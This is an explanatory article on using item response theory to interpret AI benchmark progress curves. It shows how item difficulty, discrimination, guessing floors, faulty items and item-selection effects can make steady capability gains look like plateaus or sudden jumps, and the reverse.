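# Item difficulty and item response theory in AI benchmark progress curves

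## Benchmark scores, items and latent ability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest case, an AI model gets each item either right or wrong, and its score is the share it gets right. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, first developed for school and psychological tests, that explains right and wrong answers using two kinds of hidden quantity, the test-taker's ability and the items' properties. A score depends on both, so a curve of scores over time is harder to interpret than it looks.

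ARC-AGI-1, for example, is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. There were more intermediate scores than the announcement suggests. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a secondhand account, gives at most 32% for OpenAI's earlier o1 models and 53% for a method that the researcher Jeremy Berman built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

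The models may have changed abruptly, or they may have improved steadily and happened to reach the level needed to solve these particular puzzles around 2024. Both could produce similar scores, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

### What can move a score

Most readers want a score to reflect ability, which IRT defines narrowly. Latent ability, written θ (theta), is the unobserved number that a statistical model assigns to a test-taker to account for its right and wrong answers. It need not correspond to anything like intelligence, and for an AI model it depends on how the model was run, including the prompt and the amount of computation allowed. The two o3 preview scores, for example, come from the same puzzles, but the run that scored twelve points higher was allowed more computation.

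Changing the item set can move a score just as easily, even when the model stays the same. In April 2025 ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's released version of o3, which was different from the version that produced the December result. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of puzzles, it scored no more than 3% at either setting.

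Items can also be faulty. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report errors in about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Some items have ambiguous wording, some have wrong answer keys, and some are marked by a rule that rejects a correct sum of money because of its format. They report that, with the faulty items removed, DeepSeek-R1 rises from ninth to second among eleven models, and its score rises from 80.9% to 94.6%. Deletion alone cannot explain the whole increase, because even if the model had failed every deleted item, its score would rise only to 88.7% (80.9/91.2). Something else, such as regrading, must account for the rest. Still, deleting faulty items could raise a score by almost eight points, which is large when neighbouring models in the ranking are a point or two apart.

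Chance affects a benchmark score partly through guessing. On questions with four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The score also depends on which items the benchmark happens to contain. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so it could easily score 45% on one such set and 55% on another.

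This kind of luck has little effect on scores from a big benchmark, but the other difficulties remain. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) give the example of GPT-4 scoring 86% and Claude 84% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 15,908 items in 57 subjects. If errors fall independently, luck accounts for only about 0.3 points either way in each score, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The mix of subjects still could. Truong and Koyejo call this scoring without measuring. People trust a thermometer because they know how mercury responds to heat, but for most benchmarks nobody has worked out how scores depend on ability.

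### The item curve

IRT supplies a candidate for that missing link by looking beneath the total at the individual answers. The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, holding a 1 where the model got the item right and a 0 where it did not. For every item the theory then assumes an item curve, which gives the chance of solving that item as a function of ability. (Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, calls it the item characteristic curve.)

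The simplest version is the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter logistic model because each item has just one number attached to it, its difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b, and it depends only on the difference θ − b. When the two are equal, e^0 is 1 and P is one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model solves it half the time, ignoring guessing, so ability and difficulty are on the same scale.

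If a model's ability θ is one unit above an item's difficulty b, its probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. If its ability is one unit below, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^1) = 1 / 3.718, or about 27%. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At 73% the odds are 2.718 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.718 is 1. In the Rasch model, the logit of success equals θ − b.

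Under the Rasch model, dividing one AI model's odds of answering an item correctly by another's cancels the item's difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference between their abilities. A model one logit ahead of another therefore has about 2.7 times the odds of answering correctly on every item, whether easy or hard.

Real items are rarely so uniform. Some separate strong models from weak ones sharply, while others, perhaps because their wording is muddled, barely do so at all. The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the difficulty:

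P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 for every item this is the Rasch model again. The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4, so an item with a = 1 gains at most 25 percentage points per logit. For multiple-choice questions the three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that a very weak test-taker gets the item right anyway:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a question has four equally plausible options, c would be about 0.25. The chance of success at θ = b is then 62.5%, halfway between the 25% floor and 100%. The slope at that point falls to a(1 − c)/4.

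| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | a = 1, no guessing | a = 2, no guessing | a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | under 0.1% | 26% |
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 34% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| +1 | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| +2 | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| +4 | 98% | over 99.9% | 99% |

In the column for a = 1 without guessing, a two-logit gain from −4 to −2 adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, while one from −1 to +1 adds 46. A benchmark's score curve is the average of its item curves and gives the expected score at each level of ability.

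Specialists disagree about whether items should be allowed to differ in discrimination. According to Truong and Koyejo, followers of Rasch treat his model as a requirement. In their view, an item that does not fit is measuring something else and the test-maker should drop it, because once discriminations differ, one model's lead over another depends on the item. Other practitioners prefer to keep the item and give it its own discrimination, a. Both camps make stronger assumptions, namely that a single number describes each test-taker and that, once this number is known, success on one item carries no further information about success on another. The scale also has no natural zero, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

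Truong and Koyejo note that a person may answer the same question differently on different days, whereas many AI models give the same answer every time when randomness is switched off. For such a model, a 73% probability of success is best read as a proportion across items, meaning that the model solves about 73% of a large set of items one logit below its ability.

### From human tests to AI models

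Item response theory (IRT) developed in educational testing. The American psychometrician Frederic Lord and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the two-parameter form, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) traces to work from 1952 and 1968. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. Its formula had already appeared in other settings, but Rasch added the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items they answered. Makers of large examinations such as the SAT and the GRE adopted IRT, partly because it lets them compare candidates who took different versions of a test.

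Two 2016 papers brought item response theory into AI, each using different test-takers. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues used 128 classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as test-takers and treated each data point as an item. They also added seven artificial test-takers, including one that guessed at random, one that was always right and one that was always wrong.

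Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, used people's answers to calibrate test items, then gave the items to an LSTM, a type of neural network common at the time. Each item asked whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. There were two sets of 90 items, one easier and one harder, each answered by a separate group of nearly a thousand online workers. The LSTM got 87.9% of the contradictions right in the easier set and 78.9% in the harder one, but its estimated ability was similar in both, at 1.54 and 1.78 standard deviations above the average worker. This comparison assumes that the two groups of workers were alike. On the implications in the easier set, the LSTM got 96.5% right, but its estimated ability was slightly below the average worker's because nearly everyone found those items easy.

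An ability estimate is always relative to some group. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) applied IRT to programs that play video games and warned that the estimates may change when the set of systems or problems changes. Later studies use many more items. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter IRT models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Truong and Koyejo work with a collection that covers 4,416 language models and 21,176 items, whereas a psychological test for people typically has tens to hundreds of items.

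### Volatile progress and the choice of scale

Progress is volatile when successive improvements vary widely in size around the trend, with long periods of very little improvement followed by large, sudden gains. A jump is a rise from one best model to the next that is large relative to the earlier trend on the same scale. On a different scale, the jump may be smaller or appear at a different point in the curve.

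On ARC-AGI-1, the choice of scale can change which of two gains looks larger. GPT-4o scored 5%, o1 at most 32% and the o3 preview 75.7%. Taking 32% for o1, the step to o3 is larger in percentage points, at 44 against 27 for the step to o1. If all the puzzles were equally hard, with a = 1 and no guessing, the logit of the score would equal the gap between ability and difficulty. The three scores would become −2.9, −0.8 and 1.1, and the step to o1 would be larger, at 2.2 logits against 1.9. This doesn't show that o1 was the greater advance, because the puzzles are surely not equally hard and small differences between low scores become large differences in logits. If GPT-4o had scored 3%, its logit would be half a unit lower.

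GPT-3's 0% cannot be converted, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. On a benchmark of 100 equally hard items, again with a = 1 and no guessing, a model seven logits below the difficulty would score exactly zero about nine times in ten, and a model five logits below would do so about half the time. A model could easily improve by two logits and still score zero. Scores are similarly insensitive near 100%, so a flat run of scores at either extreme is weak evidence that ability stood still. Ability could even have jumped.

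For someone forecasting sudden capability gains, such as a model acquiring a dangerous skill with little warning, the value of past jumps as evidence depends on whether they occurred in ability or only in scores. A steady trend offers limited reassurance about the next model if ability itself has jumped before. If only scores jumped, easier items might have revealed the progress years earlier. Even when θ grows steadily, though, if a harm depends on a model succeeding at one particular task and that task's item curve is steep, the risk can go from slight to serious within a generation or two of models.

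## How item difficulties shape the score curve

Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* shows how item curves combine into a score curve. In its example of a four-item test, someone of ability 1 has a 73%, 57%, 69% and 62% chance of answering the respective items correctly. These chances add up to an expected score of 2.61 out of four, or about 65%, which is what the test-taker would average over many attempts. Repeating the sum at every level of ability gives the score curve.

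The score curve is a property of the benchmark. Its shape does not depend on which models have taken the test or how many of them are strong, so progress in AI moves models along the curve without changing it. The number of points that a given amount of progress earns depends entirely on the items. Frederic Lord made this point in 1953, and Hambleton and Jones wrote in a teaching module forty years later that ability is more fundamental than a test score because the score changes with the test.

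### From item curves to the slope of the score

The link between item difficulties and scores is easiest to see with items that discriminate much more sharply than real ones. Birnbaum's 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* describes the limiting case, in which an item's discrimination a grows without limit and its curve becomes a step. A model then always succeeds on the item if its ability θ is at least the item's difficulty, and always fails otherwise. On a benchmark made of such items, the model's score is F(θ), the share of items with difficulty θ or less. Moving from ability 1 to ability 2 therefore adds 30 points if 30% of the items have difficulties between 1 and 2, and nothing if no items do.

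With real items a model has some chance of solving items above its ability and some chance of failing items below it. The expected score then becomes

S(θ) = ∫ P(θ; a, b) dF(b)

Here P is the item curve, and the integral is the average of P over the benchmark's difficulties, weighted by how often each occurs. For n items, it is the sum of the n chances of a correct answer, divided by n. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write benchmark scores in nearly the same form, but without assuming a particular shape for the item curve.

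A single item's curve has slope aP(1 − P). If all items share the same discrimination, the slope of the score curve is the average of these:

S′(θ) = a ∫ P(1 − P) dF(b)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at one quarter, where difficulty equals ability, and falls on both sides. With a = 3, the slope is 0.75 for an item at the model's ability, 0.14 for an item one unit away, and below 0.01 for an item two units away.

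The weights aP(1 − P), plotted against item difficulty b, form a hump centred on the model's ability with a total area of 1. Nearly half of that area lies within 1/a of the centre, and about 90% within 3/a. The slope of the score curve is therefore the density of item difficulties around the model's ability, smoothed over a width of about 1/a, and the score rises fastest where the items are densest. Because the score can only rise from 0 to 100%, a large gain over one range of ability leaves less to gain over the rest.

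Assuming all items have the same discrimination is a simplification. Birnbaum gives figures for five language tests, based on 3,805 test-takers, in which the items' correlations with the total score varied about five times as much as chance would produce. When discriminations differ, the chance of a correct answer rises more gradually with ability on some items than on others, so a cluster of low-discrimination items produces a gentler rise in the score curve than an equally large cluster of high-discrimination items.

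### The same progress on three benchmarks

Suppose the best model's ability rises steadily by one unit a year, and three benchmarks track it. All their items have discrimination a = 3 and can't be answered correctly by guessing. In the first benchmark, every item has difficulty 0. In the second, the difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5. In the third, half the items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty +3.

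| Ability θ | All items at 0 | Even spread, −5 to 5 | Half at −3, half at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| −3 | under 0.1% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| −2 | 0.2% | 30.0% | 47.6% |
| −1 | 4.7% | 40.0% | 49.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 60.0% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 52.4% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 89.8% | 97.6% |

When all the items are at 0, the score curve is simply the item curve. The year from θ = 0 to θ = 1 lifts the score from 50% to 95%, and the year before that lifts it from 5% to 50%. A benchmark that looked hopeless is all but finished two years later. On the evenly spread benchmark, the year from 0 to 1 adds only ten points, as does almost every other year in the table. Going from 10% to 90% takes about a year and a half on the first benchmark and eight years on the second, though the models are the same.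 (Several real benchmarks have risen about as abruptly as the first.)

Baker's exercises show a milder version of the contrast with ten-item tests. Difficulties spaced half a unit apart from −3 to 1.5 give a nearly straight score curve over most of that range, while difficulties all within 0.8 of zero give a clear S-shape.

The benchmark with two clusters produces the most misleading chart. Ability rises by one unit every year, but the score goes only from 49.9% to 52.4% in the three years from θ = −1 to θ = 2, then reaches 97.6% over the next two. During the first three years, the models can already solve nearly all the easy items but very few of the hard ones. An observer with only this chart would reasonably report a long stagnation followed by a breakthrough.

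Converting scores to logits straightens the curve when all items are equally hard, but not on the two-cluster benchmark, where the logit of the score rises by 0.1 over the three flat years and by 3.6 over the following two. On the evenly spread benchmark, percentages already track ability well, and the conversion makes steady progress seem to accelerate, because the yearly gain in logits grows from 0.4 between θ = 0 and θ = 1 to 0.8 between θ = 3 and θ = 4. No single conversion of total scores works for every benchmark, because the right one depends on how the difficulties are distributed.

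The plateau also depends on items with fairly high discrimination (a). *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (Mattos, Ruud and colleagues, 2021) applied IRT to optimisation algorithms, with 24 mathematical test functions as the items. The paper uses a = 3 to illustrate the item curve, but most of the discriminations it estimates are close to 1. These values are only a loose guide, since the unit of ability differs between studies. With a = 1 and the same two clusters, the scores at θ = −1, 2 and 4 would be 45%, 63% and 87%. Progress would speed up from 6 points a year to about 12, which is too small a change to look like a breakthrough. The curve for the evenly spread benchmark would barely change. A gap between clusters produces a plateau only when it is several times wider than 1/a.

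### Gaps and the limits of evenness

Sun and colleagues call a range of difficulty without items a coverage gap. They prove that if a model improves only on items within a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the improvement can be completely invisible, however many times one reruns the test. This result is stronger than the arithmetic above, but it assumes that a model can improve at one level of difficulty and nowhere else. In IRT with a single ability, a better model has a better chance on every item. Some of the gain therefore always appears on items outside the gap, as in the rise from 49.9% to 52.4%, and enough reruns would reveal it.

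They also propose BenchFill, a procedure that rewrites existing items to fill the gaps. Adding three items per benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. This should help someone who looks at individual items, but it would do little for the headline score. In a benchmark of 300 items, three new ones are worth one percentage point, so the plateau would remain.

Sun and colleagues measured how far item difficulties depart from an even spread in 25 benchmarks. Their index is the average distance the items would have to move to be evenly spread, as a fraction of the full range. Ten benchmarks had an index of 0.10 or more. The two-cluster benchmark in the table would have an index of 0.25, so those ten are uneven but not necessarily extreme.

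Evenness alone, however, is not enough to predict which benchmarks' scores will rise abruptly, because Sun and colleagues first rescale each benchmark's difficulties to lie between 0 and 1, which discards the width of the spread. A benchmark with difficulties spaced evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 would count as perfectly even, but with a = 3 its score would rise from 50% to 95% as θ goes from 0 to 1, just as if every item had difficulty 0.

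### One slope, two causes

To see how absolute spread and discrimination combine, it helps to have a formula for the score curve. Baker warns that in general there isn't one and that the only way to get the curve is to add up the items. An exception arises when the difficulties follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and each item curve is Φ(a(θ − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, in place of the logistic one. The substitution costs little accuracy. Birnbaum cites a proof that the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere once the logistic discrimination is divided by 1.7, so a logistic a of 3 corresponds to a normal a of about 1.8. (The choice of curve matters more for what equal steps in ability mean.)

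The derivation takes three steps. A chance of Φ(a(θ − b)) is the chance that θ exceeds b plus a normal random error with standard deviation 1/a. If one draws an item at random from the benchmark, b is itself normal with standard deviation s. The sum of two independent normal quantities is again normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, so the expected score is

S = Φ((θ − μ) / √(s² + 1/a²))

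The benchmark behaves like a single item with difficulty μ and discrimination 1/√(s² + 1/a²). Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 × √(s² + 1/a²) units of ability.

Two very different benchmarks can have the same score curve. For example, one benchmark might have items that discriminate weakly (a = 0.5) and all have the same difficulty, while another has items that discriminate strongly (a = 2) and vary in difficulty with a spread of s = 1.94. The square root is 2 for both, so both curves are at 50% at μ, 69% one unit above it and 84% two units above it. Total scores can't distinguish these benchmarks, no matter how many models are tested.

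The individual answers could distinguish the muddled benchmark from the sharp one, but averaging them into a score removes the difference. A model with ability μ has a 50% chance of solving each item on the muddled benchmark. On the sharp benchmark, it solves an item one standard deviation easier than average more than 99.9% of the time, and almost never solves an item one standard deviation harder than average.

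The same ambiguity affects any method that fits one slope to a benchmark's overall scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark slope as controlling the spread in difficulty of the tasks. Under the formula, this is only partly right, because a shallow slope can also come from items that discriminate poorly. The research organisation Epoch AI says a steep curve suggests that a benchmark will saturate quickly, which holds whatever the cause of the steepness.

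The larger of s and 1/a mostly determines the square root. When s = 2, replacing items of a = 1 with perfectly sharp ones reduces it only from 2.24 to 2. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports much smaller standard deviations in difficulty, 0.19 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 0.29 for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. If their items had a logistic discrimination of 1, then 1/a on the normal scale would be 1.7, and a spread of 0.29 would raise the square root only to 1.72, so the benchmark's score curve would be almost the same as a single item's.

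Even if a benchmark's items are all equally hard, its score will rise slowly if they discriminate poorly.

Plotting scores against time adds a third unknown, the pace of progress, to the spread of item difficulties (s) and the items' discrimination (a). If ability rises by g units a year, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 × √(s² + 1/a²) / g years. A climb of 2.56 years could therefore mean a pace of one unit a year with a square root of 1, or two units a year with a square root of 2. One benchmark's scores over time give only the ratio of the square root to the pace. Estimating the pace itself requires the models' answers to individual items, or the same models' results on other benchmarks, and even then the unit of ability is a convention.

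### Guessing floors and faulty items

So far the score has run from 0 to 100%, but real scores often cover less ground. If S₀ is the score curve without guessing or faulty items, the observed curve is roughly

S = floor + (ceiling − floor) × S₀

On multiple-choice questions, the floor of the score curve is the average of the items' guessing parameters c. One of Baker's exercises has five items with values of c between 0.20 and 0.30 that average 0.24, so even the weakest test-taker can expect to score 24%.

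Guessing floors can vary widely within one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that tasks in the Open LLM Leaderboard's version of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, have from 2 to 19 answer options. Blind guessing would therefore score between about 5% and 50%, depending on the task. Models cannot leave a question blank, because the marking program takes whichever option the model rates as most probable.

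A guessing floor compresses the rise in the score curve and hides its beginning. If the items at difficulty 0 have four options each, the score rises from 62.5% at θ = 0 to 96.4% at θ = 1, a gain of 34 points instead of the 45 without guessing. At θ = −1, the model can solve about 5% of the items without guessing and scores 28.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. That difference would go unnoticed on 100 items, where luck typically moves a guesser's score by more than four points either way. Without guessing, five correct answers out of 100 would distinguish this model from one that gets none. The floor therefore makes the score look flat for longer, and then it seems to rise suddenly. Subtracting the floor and rescaling corrects the average score but cannot recover the lost precision.

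The floor of the score curve need not equal the chance rate implied by the number of answer options. Birnbaum motivated the guessing parameter by supposing that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, but he added that the formula's usefulness does not depend on this assumption. For AI models, the assumption can fail because of memorisation. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), an IRT analysis of 11 language-model benchmarks, found many items with unusually high guessing rates and treats them as a warning that the models may have seen those items in training. If weak models have memorised some of the answers, their scores start higher, which leaves less room for later improvement.

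Faulty items cap the score. Suppose that 8.8% of the items are faulty, the error rate that Truong and colleagues reported for GSM8K, and that no model gets credit for them. The ceiling is then 91.2%. If all the sound items have difficulty 0 and a = 3, with no guessing, models at θ = 1, 2 and 4 score 86.9%, 91.0% and 91.2%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% would convert the first and last scores into abilities of 0.63 and 0.78. Three units of real progress would look like 0.15, and the analyst might well conclude that the models had stopped improving.

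A wrong answer key can lower a model's score as the model improves. On a question with four options, a blind guesser picks the wrongly keyed answer a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the subject almost never does, so the item curve slopes downwards. If all of that 8.8% were items of this kind, a model that went from guessing to mastery would lose about two points on them while gaining on everything else.

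### How a real jump can look modest

A wide spread of difficulties can also hide a jump in ability. Suppose each new best model has improved on the last by 0.1 units, and the next one improves from θ = 0 to θ = 0.5, five times the usual gain. If every item has difficulty 0 and a = 3, the score rises from 50% to 82%. On the benchmark with difficulties spread evenly from −5 to 5, it rises from 50% to 55%.

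The five-point rise is still larger than the earlier one-point steps, but noise can obscure it on a small benchmark. If the evenly spread benchmark has 100 items and the models' answers vary independently, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The one-point steps are too small to distinguish from this noise, and the five-point rise is less than two standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation would fall to about a quarter of a point, and the rise would be clear.

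Larger jumps can look ordinary too, depending on where the model starts. On a benchmark with normally distributed difficulties, s = 4 and items as sharp as before, a sudden two-unit gain in ability lifts the score from 50% to 69% if the model starts at the average difficulty, but only from 84% to 93% if it starts four units above the average. Many readers would take the smaller increase as a sign that progress is slowing.

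The benchmark with two clusters of items is the extreme case. If a single release raised ability from −1 to 1, equal to two years of progress at the earlier pace, the score would rise only from 49.9% to 50.1%. A smooth score curve is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress unless the benchmark had many items near the models' ability at the time.

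## Why benchmark items cluster in difficulty

Benchmark items can end up close in difficulty because of how makers select them, how they produce them in bulk and how many steps each one takes, even though few makers intend this. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Nobody has yet shown that items cluster in difficulty on FrontierMath Tier 4 or ARC-AGI-3, two benchmarks whose scores recently rose from near zero to very high.

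### Keeping the items that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred academic subjects. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model answered it correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

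Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) used an automatic filter to build WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Each item asks which of two candidates fits a sentence, such as whether the person who woke at nine or the one who woke at six had less time to get ready for school. They started with about 47,000 items and used RoBERTa, a language model of the time, to represent them numerically. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets and dropped up to 500 of the items that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. About a quarter of the items, 12,282, survived. The filter was meant to remove items that a model could solve from word patterns alone, but it also removed the items that were easiest for models like RoBERTa.

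Filtering out items that a current model answers correctly removes mostly easy items and keeps the hardest ones, so it doesn't produce a cluster by itself. Suppose the candidate items have difficulties spread evenly from −5 to 5, with discrimination a = 3 and no guessing, and the makers keep whatever a model of ability 0 fails in one attempt. An item of difficulty −1 is kept 5% of the time, and one of difficulty 1 is kept 95% of the time. Models of ability 0, 1 and 2 would then score about 7%, 21% and 40% on the remaining items. Scores rise up to twice as fast as on the unfiltered pool, but still fairly steadily. If the writers could produce nothing harder than 2, the same models would score 17%, 52% and 89%.

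There is some reason to expect such a limit. Somebody has to know the answer to a question, and other experts have to be able to check it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, also assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. If they are right, a contributor whose question already defeats every model has little reason to make it harder. (The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, may have pushed the other way.)

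Esposito and Zhang themselves expect a different pattern, in which models solve most items early but a long tail of hard items remains unsolved. Scores on such a benchmark would rise quickly at first and then slowly. Their account seems more plausible for benchmarks that nobody screened against strong models, since screening removes the easy majority.

### Gains that come from the selection

A model that fails an item once may have been unlucky. In the example above, the model of ability 0 failed every item that was kept, yet it would score about 7% on a second, independent attempt, because it had a fair chance of solving many of those items. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result tends to be less extreme when measured again. Keeping only the items that the model failed on four independent attempts would cut its score on the next attempt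 to about 2%.

Humanity's Last Exam shows the effect. Four of the models that screened the questions later took the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to inconsistent answers and lucky guesses. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing could add nearly five percentage points (0.24 × 0.2). Phan and colleagues decided not to filter the questions again and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

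Selecting items that one model failed also favours any other model, because two equally able models fail different items. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short programs print. The exam consisted of 889 programs that the original model had failed in all four attempts. After one round of training, four separate runs scored between 10% and 15%, against about 1% for the original model. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs not selected for failure, the same round raised the average score only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

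Schröder concludes that the first gain came largely from the item selection. Four attempts weren't enough to prevent this, probably because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. When Schröder retrained one model on the same data with a different random seed, average accuracy barely changed, but the two versions disagreed on 144 items of the fresh exam. The second and third rounds did produce real gains on that exam, of 5.0 and 2.9 points. This is one author's experiment with one small model, and the two exams used different mixes of programs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger benchmarks. Still, if a benchmark's makers selected items because models failed them, the first rise in scores after its release is more suspect than later ones.

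### Items that share a template or a skill

Benchmark makers who need many items often write a template and vary the details. If the template determines how hard an item is, all its variants are about equally hard, and a model that learns to solve one can usually solve the rest. The same can happen with items that look different but depend on one skill, such as carrying digits in addition.

The 889 programs in Schröder's exam came from only 25 templates. In one run, the third round of training raised the score by 8.1 points. The standard error of this gain is about 1.2 points if the items are treated as independent, but 2.6 after allowing for correlation between variants of the same template. The exam was therefore about as informative as one with 180 independent items.

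In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,000 deduction puzzles, from a set they call BabiQA, by which models tended to solve them. Each puzzle gives facts about which animals fear which others and asks what a particular animal is afraid of. The puzzles fell into three clusters, largely according to which animal was the correct answer. Some models apparently favoured certain animals regardless of the facts given. A new model without that habit could gain on hundreds of items at once with little improvement in deduction.

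Items can move together without being equally hard, so neither result proves that difficulties cluster. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also provides some evidence against the importance of templates. It analysed which benchmark features are associated with saturation, the point at which scores stop separating the best models. Age and test set size had the most consistent effects, while templates had no strong effect after controls. But the analysis predicted whether benchmarks had saturated, not how abruptly their scores rose, and a templated benchmark could stay near zero for years before rising suddenly.

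### Tasks with many steps

If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is p^n. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the chance of success on a 50-step task from 8% to 61%, but on a one-step task by only four percentage points.

| Chance of error per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
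| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 98% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 99% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99% | 94% | 73% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next. If each halving took the same amount of time, success on the 50-step task would stay near zero for a long time and then climb by 20 to 25 points per halving.

The curve is very steep when plotted against p but much less steep when plotted against ability. If ability is the logit of p, the item curve of a 50-step task is only about 1.4 times as steep at its midpoint as that of a one-step task, and adding more steps hardly changes this ratio.

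The number of steps has a larger effect on difficulty. For a long task of n steps, the difficulty (the ability at which p^n equals one half) is close to ln(n) + 0.37. Doubling the length adds only 0.7 logits, and a 100-step task is 1.4 logits harder than a 25-step one. A benchmark of long tasks can look varied to its makers because some tasks are four times as long as others, even though their difficulties all fall within a narrow range.

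Real tasks break these assumptions, which can make accuracy higher or lower than p^n. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than p^n. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge needed for long, simple tasks, and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models were more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their earlier mistakes, though letting them reason before answering reduced this effect.

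### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over a similar question before most of today's benchmarks existed, but they plotted performance against model size instead of date. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

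Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule can create the jump. Exact-match scoring gives credit for a multi-digit arithmetic answer only when every digit is right, so the chance of success is roughly p^n, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and n is the number of digits. When they scored GPT-3-family models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement looked much smoother. With larger test sets, they also found that some weaker models scored slightly above zero.

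The reply is persuasive for long answers scored as a whole, but less so for multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to pick one option. It also may not reassure someone who needs the whole answer to be right. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know how it relates to success on the complete task.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and plotted each group separately. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. These opposing movements cancelled out in the average, which stayed flat until the easy questions began their final rise. The plateau here comes from performance falling on some items while it improves on others, not from a lack of items near the models' ability. A simple IRT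 model with one ability does not allow such opposing movements.

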